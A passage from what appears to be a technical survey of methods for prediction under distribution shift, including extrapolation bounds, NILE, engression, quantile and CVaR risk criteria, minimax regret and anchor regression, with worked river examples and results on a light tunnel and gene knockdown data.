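The two functions agree at the edge of the support. Over a distance $\delta$, each can change by at most $\delta K$. If one rises and the other falls, they can end up as much as $2\delta K$ apart. The root mean squared error is therefore at most $\sigma + 2\delta K$. Squaring this and subtracting $\sigma^2$ gives the bound.

With $K = 2$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, each term is 4 and the bound is 8. The causal function has risk 1, so the bound guarantees only that the risk is at most 9.

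The bound of 8 is very loose. Reaching it would require the predictor to rise at slope 2 beyond the range while the true function falls at slope 2, or the reverse, with every test case at the full distance of 0.5. The noise would also have to be exactly 1 in size every time and always increase the error, which takes an extreme form of hidden confounding. If all interventions remove the confounding, the second term disappears and the bound is 4.

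The analyst can also choose a predictor that stays constant beyond the edge of the training data. With one covariate, this predictor is wrong by at most $\delta K = 1$, because the true function can change by no more than that beyond the edge. Its excess risk is then at most 3, or 1 if there is no confounding. Christiansen and colleagues leave open how sharp their bounds are.

Still, no choice of predictor removes the dependence on distance. At $\delta = 5$ the bound is 440. For classes in which all interventions preserve the confounding, Proposition 4.6 gives a bound of $12\delta^2K^2 + 32\delta K\sigma$ for the minimax predictor of one model when the true model is a different one that also fits the data. With the numbers above, this bound is 44, which is of little practical use when the best achievable worst-case risk is at most 1.

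*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) takes $K$ from the data by assuming that the function attains its smallest and largest slope, in each direction, somewhere within the observed support. This assumption gives lower and upper limits for the function outside the support, and the paper provides a consistent way to estimate them. For example, if the slopes in the training data range from 0.5 to 1, the function must rise by between 0.25 and 0.5 over the next half unit. This interval has width 0.25, compared with 2 when we know only that $K = 2$.

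The river with banks violates this assumption. Its slope is 1 throughout the training range, so the lower and upper limits coincide on a straight line and the analyst would see no uncertainty. Past the banks, the slope is 0, a value that never occurred in training.

### NILE: continuing in a straight line

Christiansen and colleagues turn the third example of Assumption 2 into a method called NILE, for "Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator". It handles hidden confounding with an instrument $A$, such as the cloud-seeding lottery, and works as follows for a single covariate:

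1. Take the smallest and largest training values of $X$ as the ends of an interval. Inside it, write the function as a weighted sum of smooth, overlapping pieces (a spline basis; the experiments use 50 pieces). Outside it, continue in a straight line with the slope at the end.
2. Apply an equal number of such pieces to $A$. This turns one instrument into 50, because identifying 50 weights takes at least 50 instruments.
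3. Choose the weights that minimise the squared error, plus $\lambda$ times the squared part of the residuals that the instruments predict, plus a penalty on curvature.
4. Set the strength of the smoothing by cross-validation. Choose $\lambda$ the way PULSE chooses its mixture, with a test at the 5% level. Then increase the curvature penalty in proportion to $1 + \lambda$, so that the larger objective doesn't drown it out.

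By Proposition 5.1, the excess worst-case risk goes to zero in probability as the sample size grows, if the causal function has the assumed form, at least one intervention removes the confounding, and some technical conditions hold. The proof is for an idealised version of the method with a fixed interval and fixed smoothing.

In the simulations, each method was fitted to 200 records from each of 100 random models, and hard interventions then set $X$ to values well beyond the training range. The comparison included ordinary regression with the same linear continuation as NILE, and a nonparametric instrumental-variable method that doesn't aim to extrapolate. Without confounding, NILE was indistinguishable from ordinary regression, with an average $\lambda$ of 0.015. As confounding increased, the average $\lambda$ rose to 2.4 and then 5.1, and ordinary regression became more biased. The nonparametric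 method was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but worse for strong interventions.

All the causal functions in this simulation were built to continue in a straight line outside the training range, so the simulation shows how much that assumption helps when it is true. On the river with banks, a straight line predicts 4 at a rainfall of 4 and has a risk of 5. A flat continuation from the edge of the training range, which is how random forests typically extrapolate, predicts 1.73 and has a risk of 1.07. If the river had no banks, the flat continuation would have a risk of 6.2 and the straight line a risk of 1.

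NILE also becomes expensive quickly with more covariates. Christiansen and colleagues expect the optimisation to be burdensome already in small dimensions.

### Noise that reaches beyond the range

In the models so far, the noise adds to $Y$ after the function has done its work. A record from the edge of the training range is then a noisy measurement of the function *at* the edge and contains nothing about what lies beyond. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, consider noise that enters earlier:

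$$Y := g(X + \eta).$$

Suppose the rain gauge misses some of the rain, so the river level depends on the recorded rain $X$ plus an unrecorded amount $\eta$. On a day with 1.7 recorded and 1 unrecorded, the river level is $g(2.7)$. The training data then include days when the river topped its banks, even though the recorded rainfall never reached the amount needed for that to happen.

The analyst can work out which days those were from the distribution of $Y$. Let $g$ be increasing and let $\eta$ have median 0. Then the median river level at recorded rainfall $x$ is $g(x)$, and the 90th percentile is $g(x + q)$, where $q$ is the 90th percentile of $\eta$. Plotted against $x$, the second curve is the first moved to the left by $q$, so the analyst can find $q$ by comparing the two curves inside the training range. The 90th percentile of the river level at the right-hand edge of that range then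 gives the value of $g$ at a distance $q$ beyond the edge.

Engression fits this kind of model with a neural network that takes the covariates and a random number $\varepsilon$ as inputs. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,|Y - g(X,\varepsilon)| - \tfrac12\,|g(X,\varepsilon) - g(X,\varepsilon')|\,\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a second, independent draw. The first term pulls the simulated outcomes towards the real ones, and the second rewards them for spreading out. The minimum is at the true distribution of $Y$ given $X$. Ordinary regression would not do, even with the right model, because it fits only the mean or one quantile and so discards the information about $q$.

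If $\eta$ is symmetric and never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, and $g$ is nonlinear, smooth and strictly monotone, engression with unlimited data recovers $g$ up to a distance $\eta_{\max}$ beyond the edge of the training data (Theorem 2). More noise therefore allows extrapolation further out. At a larger distance $\delta$, if $g$ has slope at most $L$, two functions that fit equally well can differ in the median by up to $L(\delta - \eta_{\max})$, compared with $L\delta$ for ordinary median regression.

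None of this works if the noise is added after the function is applied, as in the river example. For monotone functions with such noise, Shen and Meinshausen prove that the uncertainty just outside the support is infinite. They also show that when engression's assumption is wrong, in a quadratic model with training data at only two values of $X$, engression fits the straight line through the two points.

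An experiment on 59 prediction tasks from real datasets tested how often the assumption is useful. Each task was split so that all test cases lay outside the training range, which gave 590 configurations. Engression's squared error was more than 30% above that of the best method in 12% of configurations, compared with 34% for linear regression, 41% for a neural network trained on squared error and 62% for quantile regression forests. For nearly every pair of variables, the tasks included predicting each from the other, so the assumption cannot have held exactly in all of them.

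Engression assumes that the distribution of $Y$ given the covariates doesn't change at test time. It can extend a regression on the parents beyond the range of the training data, but it offers no protection if the covariates include a gauge that somebody moves, or if an intervention changes the confounding.

### New values of an external variable

Sometimes an external variable takes a new value and nobody intervenes on the covariates directly. Suppose the weather agency has tried seeding doses between 0 and 1 and now wants to use 3. It doesn't know how much rain a dose of 3 will bring or how the river will respond to that much rain.

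The function $g(A)$ gives the effect of the dose $A$ on the rainfall. By Proposition 4.8 of Christiansen and colleagues, generalization is possible if the data determine both $g$ at the new doses and the causal function on the training support, as long as the resulting rainfall stays within its training range. If the rainfall leaves that range, Assumption 2 is also needed.

Proposition 4.9 shows what happens if $g$ can be any continuous function. Even if the river responds linearly to rain and the analyst knows the slope $b$, generalization fails under hidden confounding. Take the valley where warm spells bring both rain and meltwater:

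$$X := g(A) + H + e_X, \qquad Y := bX + H + e_Y.$$

A predictor with slope $b + t$ has risk $2 + t^2\,(2 + g(a)^2) - 2t$ at dose $a$. If no dose changes the rainfall by more than 1, the best choice is $t = 1/3$, with a worst-case risk of 1.67. But if an untried dose changes the rainfall by 10, the same predictor has a risk of 12.7. The causal slope, $t = 0$, has a risk of 2 in both cases. For any fixed limit on the dose's effect, some other slope has a lower worst-case risk, but the risk of every other slope grows without bound as the effect grows.

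The same difficulty arises when $A$ is a label, such as the hospital a patient's record comes from. A new hospital is a new value of $A$, and without further assumptions its patients may differ from all earlier ones by any amount.

A linear $g$ removes the first unknown. If each unit of seeding adds half a unit of rain, a dose of 3 adds 1.5. If natural rainfall already varies widely, the resulting days are no wetter than some on record, and we don't need to extrapolate the river's response. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) extends this idea to cases where the variables that drive $Y$ are not on record and have to be learned from other measurements. It assumes that the external variable $A$ acts linearly on these hidden predictors, and uses this to find them. Under further assumptions, the method identifies them up to a linear change of coordinates and a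 constant, which is enough to predict the average outcome at new values of $A$, even if $Y$ depends nonlinearly on the predictors. The paper's experiments use synthetic data.

Gnecco and colleagues, whose boosted control function also assumes a linear effect of the external variable, give an example of how a predictor can look invariant in training and fail outside the range:

$$X := Z + V, \qquad Y := V + U,$$

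where $V$ and $U$ are independent and uniform between $-1$ and 1, and $Z$ is either $-1$ or 1 in training. The covariate has no effect on $Y$, so the causal function is 0, with risk $2/3$. But the sign of $X$ reveals $Z$. Subtracting 1 from $X$ when it is positive, and adding 1 otherwise, recovers $V$ exactly. This predictor's error is $U$, which is independent of $Z$, and its risk is only $1/3$. No test on the training data could find anything wrong with it.

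When $Z$ is set to 3, $X$ lies between 2 and 4, outside the range of the training data. In the example, the predictor stays at 1, its value at the edge of that range. Its error is $V + U - 1$ and its risk is $5/3$, while the causal function still has risk $2/3$. Gnecco and colleagues therefore define invariance over all distributions that can occur, not only those in the training data. To extend invariance from the training distributions to all of these, they assume either that the test covariates stay where the training data had positive probability, or that the class of functions satisfies a version of Assumption 2.

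They also point out that an analyst can sometimes choose which variables require extrapolation. The coordinates of houses in a new area are certain to be outside the training range, so a regression that predicts prices using latitude and longitude as covariates has to extrapolate. If the coordinates serve only as external variables during training, the predictor uses the other covariates, whose values may well be similar to those in the training data.

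## Is the worst case the right criterion?

Worst-case risk depends only on the environment in which a predictor does worst, however rare that environment is. Bounding the shifts makes this criterion less cautious. Another option is to replace the largest risk with a different summary of the risks across environments.

### Five ways to combine risks

Let $R_e(b)$ be the risk in environment $e$ of a linear predictor with coefficients $b$, and let $Q$ be a probability distribution over the environments where the predictor may be used.

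| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | What one must know about future environments |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | $\sup_e R_e(b)$ | Which ones are possible |
| Average | $\mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}[R_e(b)]$ | How likely each one is |
| $\alpha$-quantile | The smallest $t$ with $\Pr_{e\sim Q}(R_e(b)\le t)\ge\alpha$ | How the risks are distributed, up to the quantile |
| CVaR | $\frac1\tau\int_{1-\tau}^1 q_u(b)\,du$, where $q_u(b)$ is the $u$-quantile of the risk | How the risks are distributed in the upper tail |
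| Maximum regret | $\sup_e\,[R_e(b)-\min_{b'}R_e(b')]$ | Which ones are possible, and the lowest achievable risk in each |

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance, is the mean risk in the worst fraction $\tau$ of environments. Some authors call it the superquantile. At $\tau = 1$ it equals the average risk over all environments, and as $\tau \to 0$ it approaches the worst-case risk.

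Early work on unseen environments, from 2011 on, minimised the average risk across environments. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) argues against this because a predictor with a low average risk can still do badly in a large share of environments. It also rejects the worst case as too conservative, and proposes minimising a quantile of the risk across environments. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), but applies it to only one part of the risk. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) argues for minimising the worst-case regret.

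In the river example, let the gauge wobble with a random offset of mean 0 and variance $v$. Say that $v$ is 0 in 80% of valleys, 2 in 15% and 18 in 5%. A predictor with weight $c$ on the gauge and $1-c$ on the rain has the risk

$$R_v(c) = 1 - 2c + (2+v)\,c^2.$$

For every $c$, this increases linearly with $v$. Each criterion except regret therefore amounts to replacing $v$ with a single number $m$, and the best weight is $1/(2+m)$.

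| Criterion | Number in place of $v$ | Weight on the gauge | Risk at $v=0$ | Risk at $v=2$ | Risk at $v=18$ | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 2.33 | 0.69 |
| 90% quantile | 2 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.7 |
| CVaR, worst tenth | 10 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Worst case | 18 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
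| Maximum regret | – | 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| (Parents only) | – | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lowest achievable risk at a given $v$ is $1 - 1/(2+v)$, so a weight of $c$ has regret $(2+v)\big(c - \tfrac{1}{2+v}\big)^2$. This regret is largest either at $v = 0$ or at the upper limit $v = m$. The weight that minimizes the largest regret makes the regrets at these two values equal, which gives $c = 1/\sqrt{2(2+m)}$. This is the geometric mean of the lowest-risk weights for a sound gauge ($v = 0$) and for the worst gauge ($v = m$).

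The quantile is the only criterion here that does not depend on how bad the rare cases are. If the variance in the worst 5% of valleys were 18,000 instead of 18, the 90% quantile would still give a weight of 0.25, and the risk in those valleys would be above 1,100.

The other criteria can all lead to the parent predictor. If $v$ has no upper limit, the worst case and maximum regret both require a weight of zero. The average and CVaR also require it if the distribution of $v$ has such a heavy tail that its mean is infinite. Gauges that fail at random, with a heavy enough tail, can therefore make the parent predictor optimal among linear ones, even without an adversary.

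### An average that equals a worst case

Suppose one hydrologist thinks of gauge faults as accidents, with offsets whose mean square is $m$ across valleys. Another fears sabotage, with offsets of mean square at most $m$. The first minimises the average risk and the second the worst-case risk. For every weight $c$, both get

$$1 - 2c + (2+m)\,c^2,$$

so they choose the same predictor.

The same is true of the other linear models with bounded shifts, because in those models too, only the second moments of a shift affect the risk of a linear predictor.

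The hydrologists may still disagree about $m$. In the table, the average over valleys is 1.2 and the maximum is 18, and the resulting weights differ by a factor of six. But they would be disagreeing about how often gauges go wrong and by how much, and records of old gauges would help settle that.

### When the invariant predictor wins on average

The invariant predictor can have the lower average risk even without heavy tails. Proposition 2 of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compares it with least squares on the pooled training data in a Gaussian model where $Y$ affects another covariate, and the strength of this effect varies between environments. In the river example, the gauge becomes

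$$X_2 := kY + e_2,$$

where each valley draws its own $k$ from a distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\Sigma^2$. Averaged over new valleys, the risk of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

$$(1-a-b\mu)^2 + (1-b\mu)^2 + b^2(1+2\Sigma^2).$$

If $\mu = 0$, this equals $1 + (1-a)^2 + b^2(1+2\Sigma^2)$, and the parent predictor minimises it. A gauge that is as likely to run backwards as forwards is useless to someone who doesn't know which it does. Pooled least squares uses it anyway, because the average of $k$ over a few training valleys is rarely zero. With two training valleys, where $k = 0.5$ and $k = 1.5$, the pooled regression is $0.6X_1 + 0.4X_2$. Its risk is 0.6 on the training data but, if $\Sigma^2 = 1$, averages 1.64 in new valleys. The parent predictor has risk 1 in every valley.

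When $k$ has a non-zero mean $\mu$, the invariant predictor has the lower average risk only if $k$ varies enough. For the same two training valleys and $\mu = 1$, the pooled regression has an average risk of $0.52 + 0.32\,\Sigma^2$ in new valleys, which exceeds the invariant predictor's risk of 1 when $\Sigma^2$ is above 1.5. If $k$ is Gaussian, more than a fifth of all gauges would then run backwards. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove the general result for fixed training environments, with a threshold for $\Sigma^2$ that depends on $\mu$.

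The parent predictor can also beat the pooled regression on average without being the best predictor. For any $\mu \neq 0$, the average risk is lowest at $b = \mu/(1+\mu^2+2\Sigma^2)$, which is not zero. At $\mu = 1$ and $\Sigma^2 = 1.5$, a weight of 0.2 on the gauge and 0.8 on the rain has an average risk of 0.8, while the pooled regression and the parent predictor tie at 1. The proposition is a good argument against pooling two very different valleys. It justifies using the parents alone to minimise average risk only if the effects are centred on zero, which is not the case for most measuring instruments.

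### Anchor regression as a quantile

The anchor regression parameter $\gamma$ can be interpreted as how much larger future shifts may be than those in the training data. For Gaussian data, it also corresponds to a quantile of the conditional risk $\mathbb{E}[(Y-b^\top X)^2 \mid A]$. Lemma 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues requires $X$, $Y$ and the anchor variable $A$ to be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, but doesn't require a structural causal model. For every $b$, the $\alpha$-quantile of the conditional risk then equals the anchor regression objective with $\gamma$ set to the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

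This holds because the conditional risk is a variance plus a squared mean. For Gaussian data, the variance is the same at every value of $A$. The mean is $P_Ar$, the part of the residual that the anchor predicts. It is Gaussian, so its square is $\mathbb{E}[(P_Ar)^2]$ times the square of a standard Gaussian, which has that chi-squared distribution.

Suppose that someone has recorded how high each gauge is mounted, and that the heights are Gaussian with variance 1. With height as the anchor, the weight on the gauge is $1/(2+\gamma)$:

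| Quantile of the conditional risk | $\gamma$ | Weight on the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 68% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 3.84 | 0.17 |
| 99% | 6.63 | 0.12 |

Ordinary least squares has $\gamma = 1$, so it minimises both the average risk and roughly the 68th percentile. Setting $\gamma = 3.84$ instead minimises the 95th percentile, the risk that only one gauge in twenty exceeds, and lowers it from 0.98 to 0.83.

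The correspondence depends on the shape of the distribution. If instead two teams mount every gauge exactly 1 too high or too low, all gauges have the same squared offset, so each predictor has the same risk at every gauge. The optimal weight is then one third for every quantile, and using a larger $\gamma$ protects against offsets that neither team produces.

### Quantile risk minimization

Eastwood and colleagues minimise the quantile directly, without assuming linearity or Gaussian data. They treat the training and test environments as independent draws from the same distribution $Q$. If a predictor's $\alpha$-quantile is $t$, its risk in a new environment is at most $t$ with probability at least $\alpha$, so the analyst can choose $\alpha$ according to how often a risk above $t$ is acceptable. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the worst case over the environments that $Q$ can produce, while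 $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the average risk if the mean and median risk are equal for every predictor.

In practice the analyst has only a handful of training risks. Taken literally, they would imply that no future risk can exceed the largest one so far. Eastwood and colleagues therefore smooth them into a continuous distribution with a tail beyond the largest. The simplest version fits a Gaussian to the risks and minimises

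$$\hat\mu(b) + \Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma(b),$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the predictor's training risks, and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a standard Gaussian. As $\alpha \to 1$, this multiplier grows without limit. If some predictor has the same finite risk in every training environment, its objective stays at that risk for every $\alpha$, and the chosen predictor must do at least as well. Its $\hat\sigma$ therefore has to shrink to zero. In the limit, the method returns a predictor with equal risks, and the lowest such risk available.

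That predictor is the causal one under the conditions of their Theorem 4.4:

1. $Y$ is a linear function of observed covariates plus noise, the candidates are linear predictors, and the loss is squared error.
2. The causal predictor has the same risk in every training environment.
3. No other linear predictor has equal risks in all training environments at a level no higher than the causal predictor's.

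In the earlier example with two years of records, the gauge is sound in one year and wobbles with variance 1 in the other. All three conditions hold because any weight on the gauge makes the risks unequal. If only the variability of the rain differs between the years, the third condition fails, and the method returns the half-and-half predictor, as the search for the best invariant set did. If the river itself is more erratic in one year, the second condition fails. Methods that look for a stable conditional mean instead of a stable risk don't need the second condition.

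The predictor can converge very slowly to the causal one as $\alpha$ approaches 1. With the sound year and the wobbling year, the Gaussian version gives the gauge a weight of 0.4 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 0.27 at $\alpha = 0.95$ and 0.24 at $\alpha = 0.99$. To get the weight down to 0.1, $\alpha$ has to be within about $10^{-26}$ of 1. Such a value can't be read as a probability of success, especially with only two environments. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ has a precise meaning only when there are many environments.

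Their own simulation has 1,000 environments. It uses the graph of the running example, with a noise variance of 2 for $Y$ and a randomly drawn noise level for $X_2$ in each environment. At each quantile, the predictor trained for it had the lowest risk, and the coefficients approached 1 and 0 as $\alpha$ approached 1.

The assumption about $Q$ is the weak point. Eastwood and colleagues say that independent draws are rare in practice, since hospitals, for instance, share funders and suppliers. They suggest collecting data in ways that make the assumption more realistic, for example by training on 100 randomly selected US hospitals before deploying the system in all of them. They defend their approach by arguing that the alternatives assume particular kinds of shift, which are hard to justify and impossible to test when the mechanism is unknown. This is fair, but random sampling covers only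 existing differences between hospitals. If all of them switch to a new scanner next year, the sample will not reflect the change, whereas an analyst who knows that the scanner reading is an effect of the disease can at least see the danger.

### Environments that are merely noisy

The criteria so far, apart from regret, rank environments by their total risk. Londschien splits this risk into two parts,

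$$R_e(b) = \mu_e(b)^2 + \sigma_e^2(b),$$

where $\mu_e(b)$ is the mean of the residual in environment $e$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ is its variance. A lasting offset in the gauge adds to the first part. The second can be large simply because outcomes in that environment are hard to predict. A criterion that emphasises the worst environments may then concentrate on the noisy ones, where there is little to gain.

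Suppose that in one valley the gauge is sound, but whoever records the river level makes errors with variance 5. In a second valley, the records are exact but the gauge wobbles with variance 2. The risks are $6 - 2c + 2c^2$ and $1 - 2c + 4c^2$, respectively. Group DRO minimises the largest risk among the known groups. The first valley's risk is larger for every weight $c$ between 0 and 1, so Group DRO minimises that risk by setting $c = 0.5$. The second valley's risk is then 1, although $c = 0.25$ would lower it to 0.75. Accepting this higher risk does not reduce the recording errors in the first valley, because no predictor can reduce them.

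The 5 cancels out of the regret because it is also part of the lowest achievable risk. The weight with the smallest maximum regret is 0.35. Its regret is 0.04 in both valleys, while the Group DRO predictor's regret is 0.25 in the second valley.

Agarwal and Zhang study this problem when the test distribution is a reweighted version of the training distribution and the family of possible weights is known. They show that minimising the worst-case risk doesn't guarantee uniformly small regret, but that minimising the maximum regret does under suitable conditions. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) also minimise the maximum regret, for data with heterogeneous subgroups. Minimising the maximum regret requires knowing or estimating the best achievable risk in every environment considered.

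Subtracting a benchmark removes only noise that is the same for every predictor. Londschien points out that if the *covariates* are noisier in some environments, as with a wobbling gauge, the residual variance depends on $b$, and no fixed benchmark can cancel it. Cancelling it would suit someone worried about lasting offsets, but not someone who expects gauges to wear out and wants a predictor that is prepared for the wobble.

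### CVaR anchor regression

Londschien's method keeps the two parts of the risk separate and applies the tail average only to the squared means. With $w_e$ for the share of the data that comes from environment $e$, it minimises

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(\mu_e(b)^2\big).$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is ordinary anchor regression. For smaller $\tau$, the second term becomes

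$$\gamma\,\max_q \sum_e q_e\,\mu_e(b)^2, \qquad \sum_e q_e = 1,\quad 0 \le q_e \le w_e/\tau,$$

so the worst environments can count for up to $1/\tau$ times their share.

Like anchor regression, the method has an exact worst-case guarantee in a linear model. The shifts that ordinary anchor regression covers form an ellipsoid, whose shape comes from the average second moment of the training shifts. Each reweighting $q$ has its own second moment and therefore its own ellipsoid, and CVaR anchor regression covers all of them together. Once $\tau$ is no larger than the smallest $w_e$, this union is the convex hull of the training shifts and their mirror images, scaled by $\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma \ge 1$ it contains every shift in the training data, however rare. (The guarantee uses the average noise level, so it doesn't bound the risk in an environment that is noisier than average.)

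Londschien's first example shows why the shape matters. In river terms, two unrecorded tributaries $H_1$ and $H_2$ feed the river, and each has a gauge:

$$X = \delta_e + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = H_1 + H_2 + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The components of $H$ and $\varepsilon_X$ are independent standard Gaussians. In 90% of the data, the first gauge is off by 1 in either direction and $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 2. In the other 10%, the second gauge is off by 3 in either direction and $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 1.

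The second moment of the offsets is 0.9 for both gauges, since $0.9 \cdot 1 = 0.1 \cdot 9$. Ordinary anchor regression thus covers a circle, and to include the rare offset of 3 it needs $\gamma = 10$. The circle then also includes offsets of 3 in the first gauge, which has never been off by more than 1. CVaR anchor regression with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$ covers a diamond instead, with corners at 1 for the first gauge and 3 for the second. The assignments give these weights and risks:

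| Method | Weights on the two gauges | Risk in common environments | Risk in rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.34 and 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Group DRO | 0.34 and 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.09 and 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, $\tau = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.41 and 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 0.37 and 0.21 | 3.34 | 2.59 |
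| Best linear predictor for each | differ | 3.17 | 2.41 |

CVaR anchor regression has a lower risk than anchor regression with $\gamma = 10$ in both kinds of environment, because it gives the second gauge less weight without discarding the first. Group DRO hardly differs from least squares. The common environments have noisier rivers, so their total risk is about as high as that of the rare ones, and Group DRO therefore does little to protect against the offset of 3. If the noise were the same everywhere, Group DRO would return the same weights as CVaR anchor regression.

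By its own criterion, though, Group DRO does better, with a largest risk of 3.21 against 3.45 for CVaR anchor regression. If large offsets only ever occur where the river is calm, Group DRO gives the better guarantee. The case for CVaR anchor regression is that large offsets and calm water may have coincided by chance. At an average noise level, an offset of 3 in the second gauge gives CVaR anchor regression a risk of 3.35 and Group DRO a risk of 4.11.

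If the shifts are Gaussian, or more generally if their distribution has elliptical contours, the method offers no advantage because it gives the same predictor as ordinary anchor regression with a larger $\gamma$. For Gaussian shifts and $\tau = 0.1$, $\gamma$ is about 4.4 times as large. The method's estimates are also less precise, because they depend mainly on the few environments in the tail. In simulations of three examples with other kinds of shift or a misspecified model, this extra variance mattered little with about 1,000 records or more, and smaller values of $\tau$ gave lower test risks.

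## What have tests on real data shown?

We wrote the assignments in the river example, so we know that rain is the only parent and that nobody intervenes on the river. With measured data, an analyst seldom knows either. The easiest results to interpret come from experiments in which researchers made the changes themselves and know what they changed. Hospital records are closer to ordinary use, but nobody knows exactly how the hospitals differ.

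### A light tunnel

Kühne and colleagues played their prediction-intervention game on one of the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices that Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built as test beds for causal methods. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source and three pairs of sensors, each pair measuring infrared and visible light. A polarising filter and an extra infrared lamp affect only the third pair.

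The outcome $Y$ is 1 if the first infrared sensor reads above 12,500 on a scale that ends at 65,535. The seven covariates are the red, green and blue settings of the light source and the readings of the second and third pairs of sensors. After $Y$ is determined, a program sets the lamp and the filter according to the value of $Y$, and the tunnel takes a second round of measurements. The readings of the third pair of sensors are therefore an effect of $Y$ that someone can tamper with, like the old gauge in the river.

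The training data are 30,000 observations from three environments. In one, the lamp and the filter stay off. In the other two, they respond to $Y = 1$, with a lamp brightness of 8 or 20 (out of 4,095) and a filter rotation of 20 or 50 degrees. The third infrared sensor is then very informative about $Y$. At test time, a follower picks another way for the lamp and the filter to respond, the one that minimizes the average prediction. There are 49 candidate environments, some of which can reverse the relation between $Y$ and the sensor. Kühne and colleagues limited the follower to the 1, 2, 5, 12 or 24 candidates closest to a mild reference environment.

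Which covariates are safe? Gamella and colleagues published a partial causal graph of the tunnel. Taken at face value, it implies that the stable blanket consists of the three light settings. It also implies that the sensors are independent of one another once we know these settings, and Kühne and colleagues found that the data contradict this in most of the training environments. They suspect that something unrecorded, such as background light, reaches all the sensors. If so, the stable blanket also includes the second pair of sensors. (Gamella and colleagues had warned that a missing arrow in their graph does not rule out hidden confounding.)

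Stabilized classification, the version of stabilized regression for binary outcomes, had no access to any graph. It tested all 128 subsets of the covariates, and only the subset consisting of the light settings and the second pair of sensors was both invariant and predictive enough. When the follower had at least five environments to choose from, the predictor using this subset tied for the lowest mean squared error with a random forest that used the same covariates, so the method's contribution was finding those covariates. The follower could push down the average forecast of only one predictor, the one that used all seven covariates, and that predictor had the highest error when the follower had many environments to choose from.

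The light settings are the only covariates here that cause $Y$. A predictor that used them alone was stable, but in the reference environment it was less accurate than the predictors that also used the second pair of sensors, which are neither causes nor effects of $Y$. If Kühne and colleagues are right about the background light, those sensors help because they detect it, just as a thermometer on the mountain helps to predict a river fed by meltwater.

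The design made the task easier than usual. The experimenters defined $Y$ and their program made all the interventions, so no one could intervene on the outcome. The training environments had already varied exactly what the follower could later change. The light settings had the same distribution in every environment, so the experiment can't show how well any of these predictors work when the causes of $Y$ shift or leave the training range. The failed independence tests are good evidence that the simple graph is wrong, but the confounder remains a hypothesis.

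### Knocking down genes

Biologists can suppress single genes in living cells and measure how active the other genes are. Each suppression, called a knockdown, gives one environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applied their invariant subsets to a gene-deletion dataset in 2018. Three later papers use measurements that Replogle and colleagues published in 2022, which makes the three papers' results easier to compare.

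Shen and colleagues took the ten most active genes in cells of the human line RPE1 and predicted the activity of one from that of the other nine. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with one of the ten genes knocked down. One of these was the outcome gene, so the training data included an intervention on $Y$. Hundreds of other environments had knockdowns of genes outside the ten. For testing, Shen and colleagues kept the 50 of these in which least squares, fitted to the untreated cells, had the largest errors.

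Over these 50 environments, DRIG's largest error fell as its parameter $\gamma$ increased, but changed little once $\gamma$ was above about 5. Anchor regression also improved with $\gamma$, but its largest error was generally higher than DRIG's. We would expect this difference if knockdowns change the variances of gene activity as well as the means, because DRIG uses both. Group DRO did worse than either method.

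However, the choice of test environments favours other methods over least squares. Suppose two predictors are equally good over all environments but make their large errors in different ones. If we keep only the environments where the first does badly, the second will look better. The largest error over the 50 also need not be a method's true worst case. For example, Shen and colleagues may have left out the environment where DRIG does worst.

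Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same 50 test environments and varied the number of knockdowns available for training. For each number, they drew 20 random selections of knockdowns and trained every method on the same 5,000 or so cells. The table gives the average of the largest mean squared error. "Reweighting" is their penalty, which penalizes differences in accuracy across forecast levels. With one or more knockdowns, they computed it separately in each environment.

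| Knockdowns in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Reweighting | DRIG with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

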